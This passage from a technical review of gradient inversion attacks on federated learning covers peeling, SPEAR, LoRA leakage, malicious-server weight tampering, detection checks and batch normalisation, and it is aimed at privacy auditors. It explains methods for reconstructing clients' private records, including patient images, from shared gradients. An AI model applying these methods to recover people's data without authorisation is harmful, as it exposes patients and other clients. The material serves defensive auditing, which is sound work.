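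Fan and colleagues then improved the search with two changes. Their attack matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, because the small ones mostly add noise. Before each move, it also recalculates the direction from a point slightly further along and blends the two directions. If they differ, the move becomes smaller, which keeps the search from overshooting.

One study reviewed published federated learning projects and found that batches usually have 16 to 64 examples. On small colour photographs in batches of 64, its attack scored 19.83 dB, while the attack of Geiping and colleagues scored 9.42. An audit that relied on the older attack would have found these batches much safer than they were. Microscope images of lung and colon tissue were the hardest to recover. On these, the newer attack scored 18.40 dB with batches of 16 and 16.06 with batches of 64, so quadrupling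 the batch size lowered the score by only about 2.3 dB. The model had started from pre-trained weights, and the attacker had no generator and no data resembling the client's.

### Several local steps

A model with a single weight w shows why the attacker's task is harder when FedAvg hides the intermediate models. The model predicts w·x, and the loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the label y, so the gradient is (w·x − y)·x. Suppose w starts at 0, x and y are both 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient is −4, so the first step moves w to 0.4. The prediction is now 0.8 and the gradient is −2.4, so the second step moves w to 0.64.

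A server that has y and the update from the first step alone can calculate that x is 2. After two steps, it receives only their combined change, 0.64. If it assumes that both steps had the same gradient, it gets −3.2 for each and wrongly calculates that x is 1.6. If it simulates both steps instead, it finds that x = 2, x ≈ 3.12 and x ≈ −5.12 all fit exactly.

Du and colleagues measured this on batches of four small colour photographs, and the client used all four at every step. Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on the tissue images, but their client used a new batch of 16 at each step.

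| Local steps | Du and colleagues, search over pixels (LPIPS, lower is closer) | Fan and colleagues (PSNR in dB, higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 18.40 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 16.74 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 15.57 |
| 6 | 0.192 | not tested |
| 8 | 0.252 | 14.34 |
| 12 | not tested | 13.55 |

Both attacks perform worse with every row, but the two teams draw opposite conclusions. Du and colleagues treat any reconstruction with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable, so by their standard the attack fails from the second step on. They add that clients with thousands of examples would take far more than eight steps. Fan and colleagues found that a single step, or a single pass through the local data, was most common in practice. For their clients, one pass meant 12 steps.

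Du and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.1 themselves, and Fan and colleagues' results cast doubt on it. After 12 steps, Fan and colleagues' reconstructions had an average LPIPS of 0.345, yet three volunteers judged that 20.4% of them clearly showed the same thing as the original. For a rival attack that used a generator, the share was 0.35%. An average can hide a minority of good reconstructions, each of which may expose a patient. However, volunteers may see a strong resemblance between two different samples of the same tissue, so the 20.4% may be too high.

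The learning rate probably explains part of the disagreement. Clients in Fan and colleagues' experiment used a rate of 0.0001, so the model barely changed during a round, and twelve steps were close to one step on a batch of 192 images. In the example with a single weight, that rate would make the approximate method's answer 1.9996 instead of 1.6. An audit should therefore use the real learning rate as well as the real number of steps.

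Knowing the client's settings can make a bigger difference than it did in the previous section. Guo and colleagues attacked clients that made five passes through their data in batches of 16. An attacker who could simulate the training exactly reached 14.85 dB, while one who treated the update as a single gradient reached 11.03 dB. With batches of one, exact simulation reached only 11.51 dB, so the larger batch helped the attacker here, probably because it meant fewer steps. Guo and colleagues conclude that FedAvg resists gradient matching by itself, but they tried only the 2020 attack in this test.

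*Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) had already described an attack designed for FedAvg. The attack simulates the client's steps and uses the fact that every pass goes through the same images. It recovered more than 45% of the images from clients that took 100 local steps (ten passes through ten batches of five), though the images were handwritten characters, which are very simple.

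In Fan and colleagues' experiments, more local training also reduced the model's accuracy, from about 90% with 1 local step to 85% with 12, because each client's model fitted its own data too closely.

### Early and late rounds

Du and colleagues trained nine image classifiers for 100 rounds and attacked each model in every round. The early rounds leaked most. For VGG-11, one of the nine models, PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about round 15.

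They explain this with a measure of how sharply the gradient changes when the input changes slightly. Early in training, the gradient changes smoothly, so small adjustments to a candidate input lead the search towards the original. Later, the changes become abrupt and the search gets stuck. Another explanation, from Guo and colleagues, is that a trained model produces similar gradients for different images, which makes the images harder to tell apart.

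Both explanations concern the search, and Fan and colleagues' stronger search lost much less. In the first round, with batches of 32 tissue images, it scored 19.62 dB on a randomly initialised model and 17.73 dB on a pre-trained one. The researchers averaged their main results over attacks at six points between the start and round 10,000, and saw little difference after the first few rounds.

Training can even help an attacker who does not rely on matching. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) calculated the exact inputs to different layers of a fully connected network. For the fifth of six layers, a batch took 70 minutes on the untrained network, and 17 of 100 batches ran out of time, because that layer's inputs barely affected its outputs. After 5,000 training steps, a batch took less than a minute and the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. An audit should cover the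 first round and several later ones, because a result from one round may not hold for the others.

### Recovering a batch one example at a time

In the earlier calculation, the examples (2, 5) and (4, 1) activated the same neuron, so dividing the server's sums, (1.0, 1.6) and 0.4, gave a mixture of the two. Suppose the layer also has a neuron that only (4, 1) activates, with c = 0.2. Its weight gradient is (0.8, 0.2) and its bias gradient is 0.2, so division recovers the example (4, 1).

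The server can now run (4, 1) through its copy of the model and calculate what this example added to the shared neuron, which is (0.4, 0.1) and 0.1. Subtracting these from the sums leaves (0.6, 1.5) and 0.3, and dividing the first by the second gives (2, 5). The server has recovered both examples exactly, even though no neuron's gradient came from (2, 5) alone.

In September 2026, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi turned this into an attack on large batches. The attack recovers every isolated example, subtracts them all, and repeats with any examples the subtraction has isolated. They call the process peeling, after a method for decoding messages that have lost pieces in transmission.

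The server needs an example's label to calculate the example's contribution to the gradient. It tries every label and keeps the one that correctly predicts the bias gradient of the neuron that isolated the example. No label fits a mixture of examples, so the same check detects mixtures. The server must reject them because subtracting one would corrupt every later recovery. With this check, the server can also tell which recoveries are genuine without seeing the originals, which it cannot do with gradient matching.

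With an honest-but-curious server, the attack recovered these shares of the examples:

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The percentage of images exposed can mislead, because a larger batch can have a lower rate but expose more images. On ImageNet, a batch of 128 exposes about 121 images, nearly twice as many as a batch of 64. A batch of 256 still exposes about 45, each reconstructed exactly. An audit should report the number of people exposed as well as the rate.

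Peeling works because some neurons respond to very few inputs, and it stops when every remaining neuron responds to at least two unknown examples. In one batch of 256, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples in successive passes, starting with the most unusual ones, and then stopped after 61. If each neuron responded to a random half of the examples, peeling could not start, because in a batch of 100 the chance that exactly one example activates a given neuron would be about 1 in 10²⁸.

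These results come from a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in a fully connected first layer, random starting weights and a single FedSGD gradient. The experiments used 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than most training uses. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg and convolutional first layers to future work, so the figures do not apply to ordinary image classifiers. They are more relevant to models for tabular data, which often begin with a fully connected layer. On a table of phone sensor readings, the attack recovered every example in batches of 64 and 47.5% in batches of 128.

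### Recovering a whole batch without isolated examples

*SPEAR* had already shown that an attacker does not need isolated examples. Like peeling, it works on a fully connected layer followed by a ReLU. If the batch has 20 examples, every neuron's weight gradient is a mixture of the same 20 inputs, in amounts given by the neuron's values of c. The attacker can use standard algebra to find the number of inputs, but many different sets of 20 could produce the same gradients. The right set can be identified because the ReLU makes about half of the true values of c zero in an untrained network, while a wrong set produces hardly any zeros.

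The attack picks 19 neurons at random. If one of the 20 examples left all 19 inactive, the attack can calculate that example's c at every other neuron, up to a common factor. Many of these values will be zero, which confirms that the pick succeeded. Once it has done this for all 20 examples, it can solve for the inputs. A particular example has a 1 in 2¹⁹ chance of leaving all 19 neurons inactive, so about one pick in 26,000 succeeds, and a graphics processor can try that many quickly. With 100 examples, about one pick in 6 × 10²⁷ would succeed.

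Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues recovered 99 out of 100 batches of 20 ImageNet photographs, in under three minutes each. The success rate was the same at 224 by 224 pixels and at 720 by 720, so higher resolution, which hampers gradient matching, gave no protection here. The practical limit was about 25 images per batch, but when they used gradient matching to suggest which neurons to pick, the attack recovered six out of ten batches of 100 images.

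They also show that when the layer is much wider than the batch, its gradient almost always retains everything about the layer's inputs, so a larger batch protects the data only by making the search longer. *SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by replacing the random picks with an optimiser that moves step by step towards combinations with more zeros. With 1,000 neurons in the layer, it recovered every batch of 65 small photographs, 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 150. A batch size that is safe for a narrow layer may therefore be unsafe for a wide one.

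Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi put the limit of this attack at about 65 examples for 1,000 neurons, which does not account for the 41% result for batches of 100. The two attacks are also hard to compare, because success is measured in complete batches for *SPEAR++* and in single examples for peeling.

Local training did not stop the attack either. In one test, each client trained on 150 images for 15 passes in batches of 30, or 75 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01. The average PSNR was above 25 dB in 92% of cases. That threshold is looser than the 90 dB required in the single-step tests, but a reconstruction that meets it is still very close to the original. The result contradicts Du and colleagues' statement that an honest-but-curious server can use analytic attacks only on single images and shallow models. It does not contradict their results for gradient matching, because the network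 was fully connected and 4,000 neurons wide.

In a convolutional network, these attacks recover only the input to the first fully connected layer, which is an internal summary of each image. Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues recovered these summaries almost perfectly from VGG16, a common image classifier, in batches of 16. The photographs they reconstructed from the summaries were still imprecise, with an LPIPS (a measure of perceptual difference, where lower is better) of 0.362, compared with 0.562 for gradient matching alone.

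### Secure aggregation as a larger batch

In the usual protocol for secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on secret random numbers. One client adds them to its update and the other subtracts them, so they cancel when the server sums the updates. Suppose one client has the example (2, 5) and a bias gradient of 0.3, and another has (4, 1) and 0.1. If their secret number for the bias gradient is 7, they send 7.3 and −6.9. The server can't interpret either number alone, but the two add up to 0.4, the sum of the bias gradients. The weight gradients are masked in the same way and add up to (1.0, 1.6).

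These are the same sums that the server received when one client had both examples. Under FedSGD, the server receives the same sum from ten clients with 30 examples each as it would from one client with all 300 in a batch, so the evidence on batch size applies directly. If four clients each had 64 ImageNet photographs and the small network from the peeling experiments, the attack's success rate would fall from 99.7% to about 17.5%. The sum would also not show which client a recovered photograph came from, although a face or a name in the photograph could.

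Fan and colleagues tested secure aggregation with clients that each trained on 192 images over 12 local steps. Their attack became much weaker with two clients and failed with three, or 576 images in total. However, the protocol added 702 seconds per client to each round, compared with 2.6 seconds for the training itself. They suggest encrypting only the largest 80% of the gradient entries, which would cut this overhead by about a fifth.

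The number of clients needed in the sum depends on the model. Three were enough against gradient matching on a ResNet10, but a model with a wide, fully connected first layer might need many more. Clients also reduce the protection if they share what they know with the server. If all but one do, the server can subtract their updates from the sum to get the last client's update. With only two clients, as in the Swedish pilot, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

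A malicious server can bypass aggregation. Guo and colleagues describe an attack in which the server sends different weights to different clients so that the sum reveals one chosen client's update. In another attack, the server gives each client its own version of an added layer, which lets it separate the clients' contributions after aggregation.

Large batches are no better a defence against a malicious server. One attack inserts a layer in which each neuron responds only to images above its own brightness threshold. If only one image in the batch has a brightness between the thresholds of two neighbouring neurons, subtracting their gradients isolates that image. With 1,000 thresholds, Guo and colleagues recovered all 64 of their ImageNet test images in batches of 32, and 61 of them in a single batch of 64. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 98% of ImageNet examples in batches of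 300 by changing only the biases of the existing first layer.

Secure aggregation also does nothing to hide the combined model, so the attacks that IMY considered would work just as well.

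## Which model architectures leak most?

A model's architecture can determine whether a batch leaks. An attack recovered nearly every photograph in a batch of 64 from the gradient of a small network with a wide fully connected first layer, while gradient matching on a ResNet-18 performed poorly even with batches of 30. Auditors therefore examine a model's layers before attacking it, to learn which attacks could work and which parts of the gradient to target first.

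### Fully connected first layers and biases

Models that begin with a wide fully connected layer, as many models for tabular data do, leak the most, because dividing that layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients can recover the client's records themselves. More neurons make it more likely that one responds to only a single record, which is how peeling starts.

Biases make the division possible. Without them, the server in the earlier example would have the weight gradient (0.6, 1.5) but nothing to divide it by. It could calculate that the second feature is 2.5 times the first, but the record could be (2, 5) or (4, 10). Leaving out biases is weak protection, because a photograph multiplied by an unknown constant is still recognisable, and one known value in a table, such as a column that always contains 1, fixes the scale of the others.

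### One small network, changed one detail at a time

Du and colleagues measured how biases and other details of ConvNet, a small image classifier, affect leakage. Its filters each cover 3 by 3 pixels (the kernel size), and it has ReLUs, two max-pooling layers and a dropout layer. They changed one detail at a time, ran a gradient-matching attack, and compared the result with the attack on the original network.

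| Change to the network | LPIPS (lower is closer to the original) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0044 |
| No max pooling | 0.0000 |
| No ReLU | 0.0011 |
| Kernels of 4 by 4 | 0.0012 |
| No dropout | 0.0043 |
| Padding of 2 pixels instead of 1 | 0.0071 |
| Kernels of 2 by 2 | 0.0299 |
| No biases | 0.0327 |
| Padding of 3 pixels | 0.0506 |
| Kernels of 1 by 1 | 0.1507 |

Max pooling divides a layer's output into small squares and passes on only the largest value from each. The other values have little influence on the gradient, so a network without pooling gives an attacker more information. ReLU also discards negative values. Padding puts a border of zeros around a layer's input, and a wider border fills more of the output with values that don't depend on the picture.

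Kernel size affects leakage because it determines how many gradient values the server receives from each filter. The filter slides across the image, and at each position the pixel under a given weight is multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with the filter's output there. The weight's gradient is the sum of these products. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights for each colour channel, so the server receives nine such sums per channel. A 1 by 1 filter provides only one, which contains very little information about where anything in the picture is.

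Du and colleagues list dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, among the details whose removal makes a model much more vulnerable. Their figures with and without dropout differ by only 0.0001, which is too little to support this claim.

These results come from one network that leaked almost perfectly to begin with. Removing the biases raised LPIPS about sevenfold, but it stayed far below 0.1, the level at which Du and colleagues treat an image as unrecognisable. Only the 1 by 1 kernels raised it above that level, and a classifier made entirely of such filters could hardly detect shapes. The experiment is good evidence of whether each detail increases or reduces leakage, but poor evidence of how much it would matter in a larger network or in combination with other details.

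The effect of the activation function also depends on the attack. ReLU hampers gradient matching, but *SPEAR* and peeling rely on the zeros it creates. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that adjusts a generator's parameters until the gradients match. It worked on a ResNet-18 with sigmoids, which squeeze every number into the range from 0 to 1, but failed with every other activation function they tried. They found that most values entering the sigmoids lay between −2 and 2, where the function is almost a straight line, and suggest that this makes the whole network easier to invert. Few current models use sigmoids between their layers, but this attack is worth trying on those that do.

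### Counting the equations in a convolutional layer

The division attack cannot recover the inputs to convolutional layers, but an attacker can sometimes compute them exactly with another method. In *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) use division to recover the input to the first fully connected layer, which is also the output of the last convolutional layer. They then work backwards, solving a set of linear equations for each layer's input until they reach the image.

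A convolutional layer gives an attacker two kinds of equation for the input. Each weight's gradient is a sum over the input pixels, which gives one equation per weight. Each output value is also a sum over input pixels, which gives one equation per output if the attacker can undo the activation function. The attack needs at least as many independent equations as the input has values.

Whether an exact solution exists can depend on how much the first layers shrink the image. Suppose a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 values to recover, enters a layer with 12 filters of 5 by 5. Each filter has 25 weights for each of the three colour channels, so the gradients provide 900 equations. Each of the layer's outputs provides one more. If the layer halves the height and width, it has 16 × 16 × 12 = 3,072 outputs, and the total of 3,972 equations could be enough. If it reduces them to a quarter,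 it has only 768 outputs, and the total of 1,668 is too few.

The number of equations depends on the activation function. A sigmoid can always be inverted, so every output supplies an equation. A ReLU output of zero shows only that its input was not positive. In the example with 3,072 outputs, at least 71% of them would have to be above zero to supply enough equations.

Eltaras and colleagues tested the attack on single images and networks with only a few convolutional layers. It took about 6 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, with an average squared error of 0.0000002. The original gradient-matching method from 2019 took about a minute, with an error of 0.09. Eltaras and colleagues also cut the number of filters in one network's last convolutional layer from 128 to 3 and still recovered the image, so having few filters in a late layer does not necessarily prevent leakage.

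Large photographs are harder to reconstruct by the same arithmetic. One colour channel of a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and each 7 by 7 filter supplies 49 gradient equations for that channel. The first layer would need at least 1,024 filters for the gradients alone to determine the channel, but ResNet-18 has 64 filters in that layer.

### Skip connections, parallel filters and depth

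Skip connections help deep networks train, but they also keep the gradients of the first layers informative about the input. A skip connection adds a layer's input directly to its output, which prevents the error signal from fading on its way back from the network's output to its first layers. In a simplified network where every layer has one weight w, a plain layer multiplies the backward signal by w, and a layer with a skip connection multiplies it by w + 1. If w is 0.1, ten plain layers shrink the signal to a ten-billionth of its size, while ten layers with skip connections increase it to 2.6 times its size.

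Du and colleagues cut the skip connections of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 one at a time. Every cut made the reconstruction worse, and some made it fail. Cutting the connections closest to the input had the largest effect. In DenseNets, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, removing some connections made most reconstructed images unrecognisable, and removing more made the attack fail completely. This is rarely practical as a defence, because the networks need these connections to train well.

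GoogLeNet and Inception-v3 apply filters of several sizes in parallel within each block. When Du and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet using its full gradient, the attack failed by their standard, with an LPIPS of 0.205. It succeeded, with an LPIPS of 0.088, when they matched only the gradient of the first such block, which has 2.3% of the parameters. The same change lowered LPIPS for Inception-v3 from 0.267 to 0.086. The attack did better with far less information because the smaller matching problem was easier to solve. An auditor who tried only the full gradient would have passed both models, so auditors should also attack individual blocks, starting with the early ones.

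Depth may not be a reliable protection against gradient leakage. Guo and colleagues found that the 2020 attack recovered less as they moved from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, and that it reconstructed single images from a ResNet-50 less well than batches of 64 from a ResNet-18. They recommend more complicated networks as a defence. However, a ResNet-50 has more parameters than a ResNet-18, so it gives an attacker more gradient entries to match. Guo and colleagues attribute the poorer reconstructions to the attack's search, which gets stuck more easily in deeper networks. A better search might therefore remove the advantage.

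### Image classifiers at full size

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) tests whether modern image classifiers leak under conditions that favour the attacker. Five of its seven authors work at Scaleout, one of the companies behind LeakPro, and the attack code is part of LeakPro.

Valadi and colleagues tested five unmodified networks trained on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Swin-T and SwinV2-T restrict this exchange to small windows. ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network, and MaxViT-T combines the transformer and convolutional approaches. The client sent the gradient of a single photograph, and the attacker knew its label. Dropout was switched off because earlier work had shown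 that an attacker can infer which neurons dropout disabled when the batch has fewer than four images. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each network and ran it 30 times from different random starts.

SSIM, the score they used, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of two images, and identical images score 1.

| Network | Images in the batch | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
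|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 1 | 0.387 | Rough shapes and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1 | 0.343 | Traces of the overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | 1 | 0.338 | Traces of the overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | 1 | 0.214 | Almost only noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 0.017 | Almost only noise |
| Swin-T | 2 | 0.108 | Almost only noise |

Only Swin-T leaked anything recognisable, and adding a second image to the batch stopped the leak. ConvNeXt-T's SSIM score was nearly as high as Swin-T's because SSIM also increases when the overall colour matches, so Valadi and colleagues inspected the reconstructed images as well. All five networks have skip connections, which increase leakage in a ResNet-18, but four leaked nothing recognisable, so skip connections alone are not enough to make a modern network leak.

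The tuning and repeated runs make these failures more convincing than most, but all were on one photograph. Valadi and colleagues drew five photographs at random and kept the one that Swin-T leaked best. This is reasonable for showing what Swin-T can leak, but another photograph might have leaked more from ConvNeXt-T or ViT-B/16. The networks were also fully trained, so the results are weaker evidence about the early rounds of training from random weights.

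The attack could also have been stronger. The search followed the 2020 method, without the changes that let Fan and colleagues recover batches of 64 skin images at the same resolution from a ResNet10. It also used no learned information about what photographs look like. Valadi and colleagues point out that GradViT, a 2022 attack that takes such information from a separate pre-trained network, reconstructed photographs of 224 by 224 pixels from vision transformers. GradViT's developers found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks. Valadi and colleagues do not extend their conclusions to such attacks.

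### The same networks on small images

The first layers of an ImageNet model, called the stem, shrink the picture early to save computation. ConvNeXt-T places its first filters four pixels apart, so a 224 by 224 image becomes a grid of 56 by 56 positions. A 32 by 32 image would become an 8 by 8 grid, which is too coarse for good classification. Engineers adapting these models to small images therefore make the stem shrink the picture less. When Valadi and colleagues placed ConvNeXt-T's first filters one pixel apart, its accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points.

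With adapted stems and 32 by 32 images, Swin-T and SwinV2-T both leaked enough to reconstruct images accurately, even when the search started from pure noise. SwinV2-T had resisted in its standard form. ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-T and MaxViT-T still resisted. Their reconstructions were good only when the attacker started from a noisy copy of the real image, which no real attacker would have.

This comparison doesn't show whether the stem or the resolution made SwinV2-T leak, because both changed at once. The small images have 49 times fewer pixels than the large ones. The comparison again used a single target image per setting.

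An auditor therefore needs to know how a model has been adapted as well as which architecture it uses. A hospital that adapts a Swin model to small image patches should not rely on results for the standard version, and a successful attack on an adapted model is weak evidence that the standard one leaks. Valadi and colleagues warn against applying their reassuring results to common medical imaging models, which are often small convolutional networks at low resolution and resemble the set-ups that leaked in their tests.

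### Fine-tuning small added modules

Many projects start from a large pre-trained model and train only small modules that they add to it. Clients then send far fewer numbers. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

y = W·x + B·A·x

If x and y each have 384 values, W has 147,456 weights. With a rank of 16, A is a 16 × 384 matrix and B is 384 × 16, so the client trains and shares gradients for only 12,288 weights.

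The gradient of B depends on x only through A·x, which has 16 values, while x has 384. The gradient of A contains x multiplied by factors that depend on B. LoRA usually starts with B at zero, which makes these factors zero, so the first gradient reveals only A·x. Once B has changed, the gradient of A also contains information about x. An audit of LoRA should therefore cover later rounds too, even though early rounds usually leak most when clients train the whole model.

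Guo and colleagues attacked vision transformers that clients fine-tuned with LoRA. The attacking server received only the LoRA gradients. It recovered small images fairly well, including faces, but failed on full-resolution ImageNet photographs. Smaller pre-trained models leaked less, possibly because their LoRA matrices have fewer entries.

Badiya and colleagues examined why reconstructions from LoRA gradients so often have patches in the wrong places. A vision transformer adds to each patch a positional embedding, a list of numbers that marks its location. LoRA normally leaves these embeddings frozen, so they have no gradient. The gradients of LoRA's A and B matrices sum the contributions of all patches, which mixes their locations together. In these experiments, the server specifies a model with extra, trainable positional embeddings in every block after the first. The gradients of these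 embeddings have a separate entry for each location, which helps the attack put the patches in order.

With single images of 32 by 32 pixels, the extra embeddings raised the PSNR of an attack with a generator from 15.77 to 25.91 dB. On faces at 128 by 128 pixels, it rose from 11.71 to 19.54 dB. At rank 16, the extra embeddings still added more than 10 dB, so a lower rank did not remove the problem. Larger batches and local training reduced leakage more. When clients with 16 images each took between two and eight local steps, the attack's best result was 13.58 dB, although the extra embeddings still improved it by more than 2 dB.

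The attacker's generator was trained on images similar to the client's, so these figures apply to a server that already has such data. They also show that leakage depends heavily on who designs the model. An audit of an ordinary LoRA-tuned transformer would have measured about 16 dB and would not have covered the version with extra embeddings. The extra embeddings add almost no computation, so clients might well accept them. A cautious client could insist on keeping all positional embeddings frozen.

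Other projects fine-tune adapters, which are small new layers placed between a model's frozen layers. *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on adapters. Badiya and colleagues explain that this attack needs a malicious server to plant altered weights in the model before sending it out. When they tested the attack, it recovered nothing once training had changed the planted weights.

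### How a server can make a safe model leak

A malicious server can get around an architecture's resistance to leakage by inserting a fully connected layer in front of the model, such as the one with brightness thresholds. It can then recover records by division even if the rest of the network is a deep ResNet. The drawback is the layer's size, since 1,000 neurons that each read every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph need about 150 million weights, more than ten times as many as all of ResNet-18.

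The server can instead keep the architecture and change some of its weights. If it sets the convolutional filters to pass each pixel on unchanged, the image reaches the fully connected layers almost intact. Another method changes the last layer so that examples of one class produce much larger gradients than all others. The batch average is then almost entirely the gradient of one example.

The attacker still has to reconstruct that example, usually by gradient matching, so the architecture still matters. Guo and colleagues found that batch size did not affect this attack, but that higher resolutions and more complicated networks weakened it. The attack also worked better on trained models than on untrained ones, whereas ordinary gradient matching works better on untrained models. A set-up protected by its batch size, as Swin-T was in the tests by Valadi and colleagues, could lose that protection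 entirely.

Tampering is hardest to notice when the server trains the model's weights instead of setting them by hand, because they then look like those of any trained network. In an attack called SEER, the server trains the weights together with a secret decoder, so that the decoder can pick out one image with a chosen property, such as the darkest in the batch. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports that SEER can isolate an image from a batch of 512 in more than 90% of cases.

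### How clients can detect tampering

Inserted layers are the easiest to detect. Wang and Li note that the standard functions for loading weights in PyTorch and TensorFlow compare the server's weights with the client's definition of the model. If the server has added a layer, the function reports an error or ignores the extra weights, and the attack fails without any special defence. This works only if the client has its own copy of the definition, so it doesn't protect a phone app that downloads the model's structure along with its weights.

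To check for reset weights, the client can take each filter in the first convolutional layer and divide its largest weight by the sum of the others, using absolute values. This ratio is 0.125 for a 3 by 3 filter with nine equal weights. It is infinite for a filter that only copies a pixel, because that filter has one large weight and eight zeros.

The client can also check gradients before sending them. For every layer, it measures the size of each example's gradient and divides the largest by the sum of the rest. In a batch of four, sizes of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a score of a third, while sizes of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 3. A score above 1 is suspicious because one example dominates the update. This check detects the attack that magnifies one class, which produces an infinite score. However, Wang and Li found that it misses the inserted layer with thresholds, whose scores stayed close to 0 because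 the layer separates many records at once and none of them dominates. The check also misses SEER, whose training keeps the gradients at similar sizes.

Wang and Li therefore propose a short trial run before each round. The client trains the new model for five steps on 128 of its own examples and records the mean, spread and largest value of the weights in the layers attackers usually target. For batch-normalisation layers, it records the activations instead. It then checks whether any of these figures differs sharply from its earlier values. The trial took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. A ResNet-18 that had not been tampered with produced scores up to about 4,000, while one with a magnified class reached almost 100 billion.

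They present the method as a defence against every known attack of this kind, but the detailed scores in the body of the paper are for the class-magnifying attack, which the gradient check already catches. They argue against SEER mostly on practical grounds, because it needs batch normalisation, which many newer models have replaced, and because several local steps overwrite the server's adjustments. A client that uses batch normalisation and sends single gradients has neither protection. Valadi and colleagues cite *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2026) as showing that clients can detect manipulated models.

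An audit of the honest model does not cover a tampered one. The auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the approved architecture so that clients can refuse any other. The weights change every round, so the auditor cannot fingerprint them in advance, and clients have to inspect them each time.

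## How does normalisation change the risk?

Most deep image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network to keep them in a similar range during training. The best-known kind, batch normalisation, stores averages computed from the client's data, and an attacker who obtains them can reconstruct images more accurately. But it also mixes information across the examples in a batch, which makes the gradient harder to invert.

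### How batch normalisation works

A batch-normalisation layer treats each channel (the output of one filter or neuron) separately. It computes the mean m and the variance v of the channel's values across the batch, and then rescales every value u:

û = (u − m) / √(v + ε)

output = γ·û + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The client trains the scale γ and the shift β along with the model's other parameters.

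Suppose a channel has the value 2 for one example and 6 for a second. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are −1 and 1. If the second example were 0 instead of 6, the mean and standard deviation would both be 1, and the first example's normalised value would be 1 instead of −1. In a convolutional layer, the mean covers every position in every image, so the layer also works on a batch of one image.

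Once a model is in use, a patient's prediction should not depend on who else is in the batch. The layer therefore also keeps running statistics, which are averages of the batch means and variances it has seen. *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (2024) gives the rule for updating the running mean M after each batch:

new M = (1 − ρ)·old M + ρ·m

The number ρ is the momentum, usually 0.1. In training mode, the layer normalises with the current batch's mean and variance and updates the running statistics. In inference mode, it normalises with the running statistics and leaves them unchanged. Clients normally train in training mode, but engineers who fine-tune a pre-trained model sometimes freeze its batch-normalisation layers, which keeps them in inference mode.

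### Why training mode hampers inversion

In training mode, the layer discards the mean and scale of each channel. The pairs 2 and 6, 12 and 16, and 4 and 12 all become −1 and 1, so the later layers receive the same numbers in each case. An attacker who has the batch's statistics, here a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, can reverse the calculation and recover 2 and 6.

Training mode also defeats the simple division attack. Adding the same amount to every value in a channel raises the mean by that amount and leaves the normalised values unchanged. So if a batch-normalisation layer directly follows a fully connected layer, changing a neuron's bias has no effect on the loss. The bias gradient is then zero, and the server cannot divide by it. In inference mode the bias affects the loss, so the attack works again.

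Gradient matching becomes harder in training mode because, as Valadi and colleagues explain, the gradient depends on statistics of the input that the attacker is trying to find. Changing one pixel of a candidate image changes the channel's mean and variance, which changes every other value in the channel. In inference mode, the normalisation layer only multiplies each value by one fixed number and adds another.

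The gradients of the layer's own parameters leak a little information in either mode. *Gradient Leakage Defense with Key-Lock Module for Federated Learning* (2023) shows that the gradient for γ contains the normalised values, multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. A client that sends this gradient therefore reveals something about its data even if it withholds its running statistics.

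### Attacks that use the statistics

Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, introduced GradInversion, an attack that adds the statistics to gradient matching as a further penalty:

R(x′) = Σ ( ‖m(x′) − M‖ + ‖v(x′) − V‖ )

The sum runs over the batch-normalisation layers. For each layer, m(x′) and v(x′) are the means and variances that the candidate batch produces, and M and V are the reference values the attacker wants to match.

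GradInversion's success depended on where its normalisation statistics came from. On batches of eight ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels and a ResNet-50, it reached an LPIPS of 0.484 (lower means closer to the true image) with the exact statistics of the client's batch, and 0.633 with the network's running statistics, which describe the original training data as a whole. The 2020 attack of Geiping and colleagues scored 0.749. GradInversion also runs several searches at once and pulls them towards a common image, so the statistics explain only part of its lead over the older attack.

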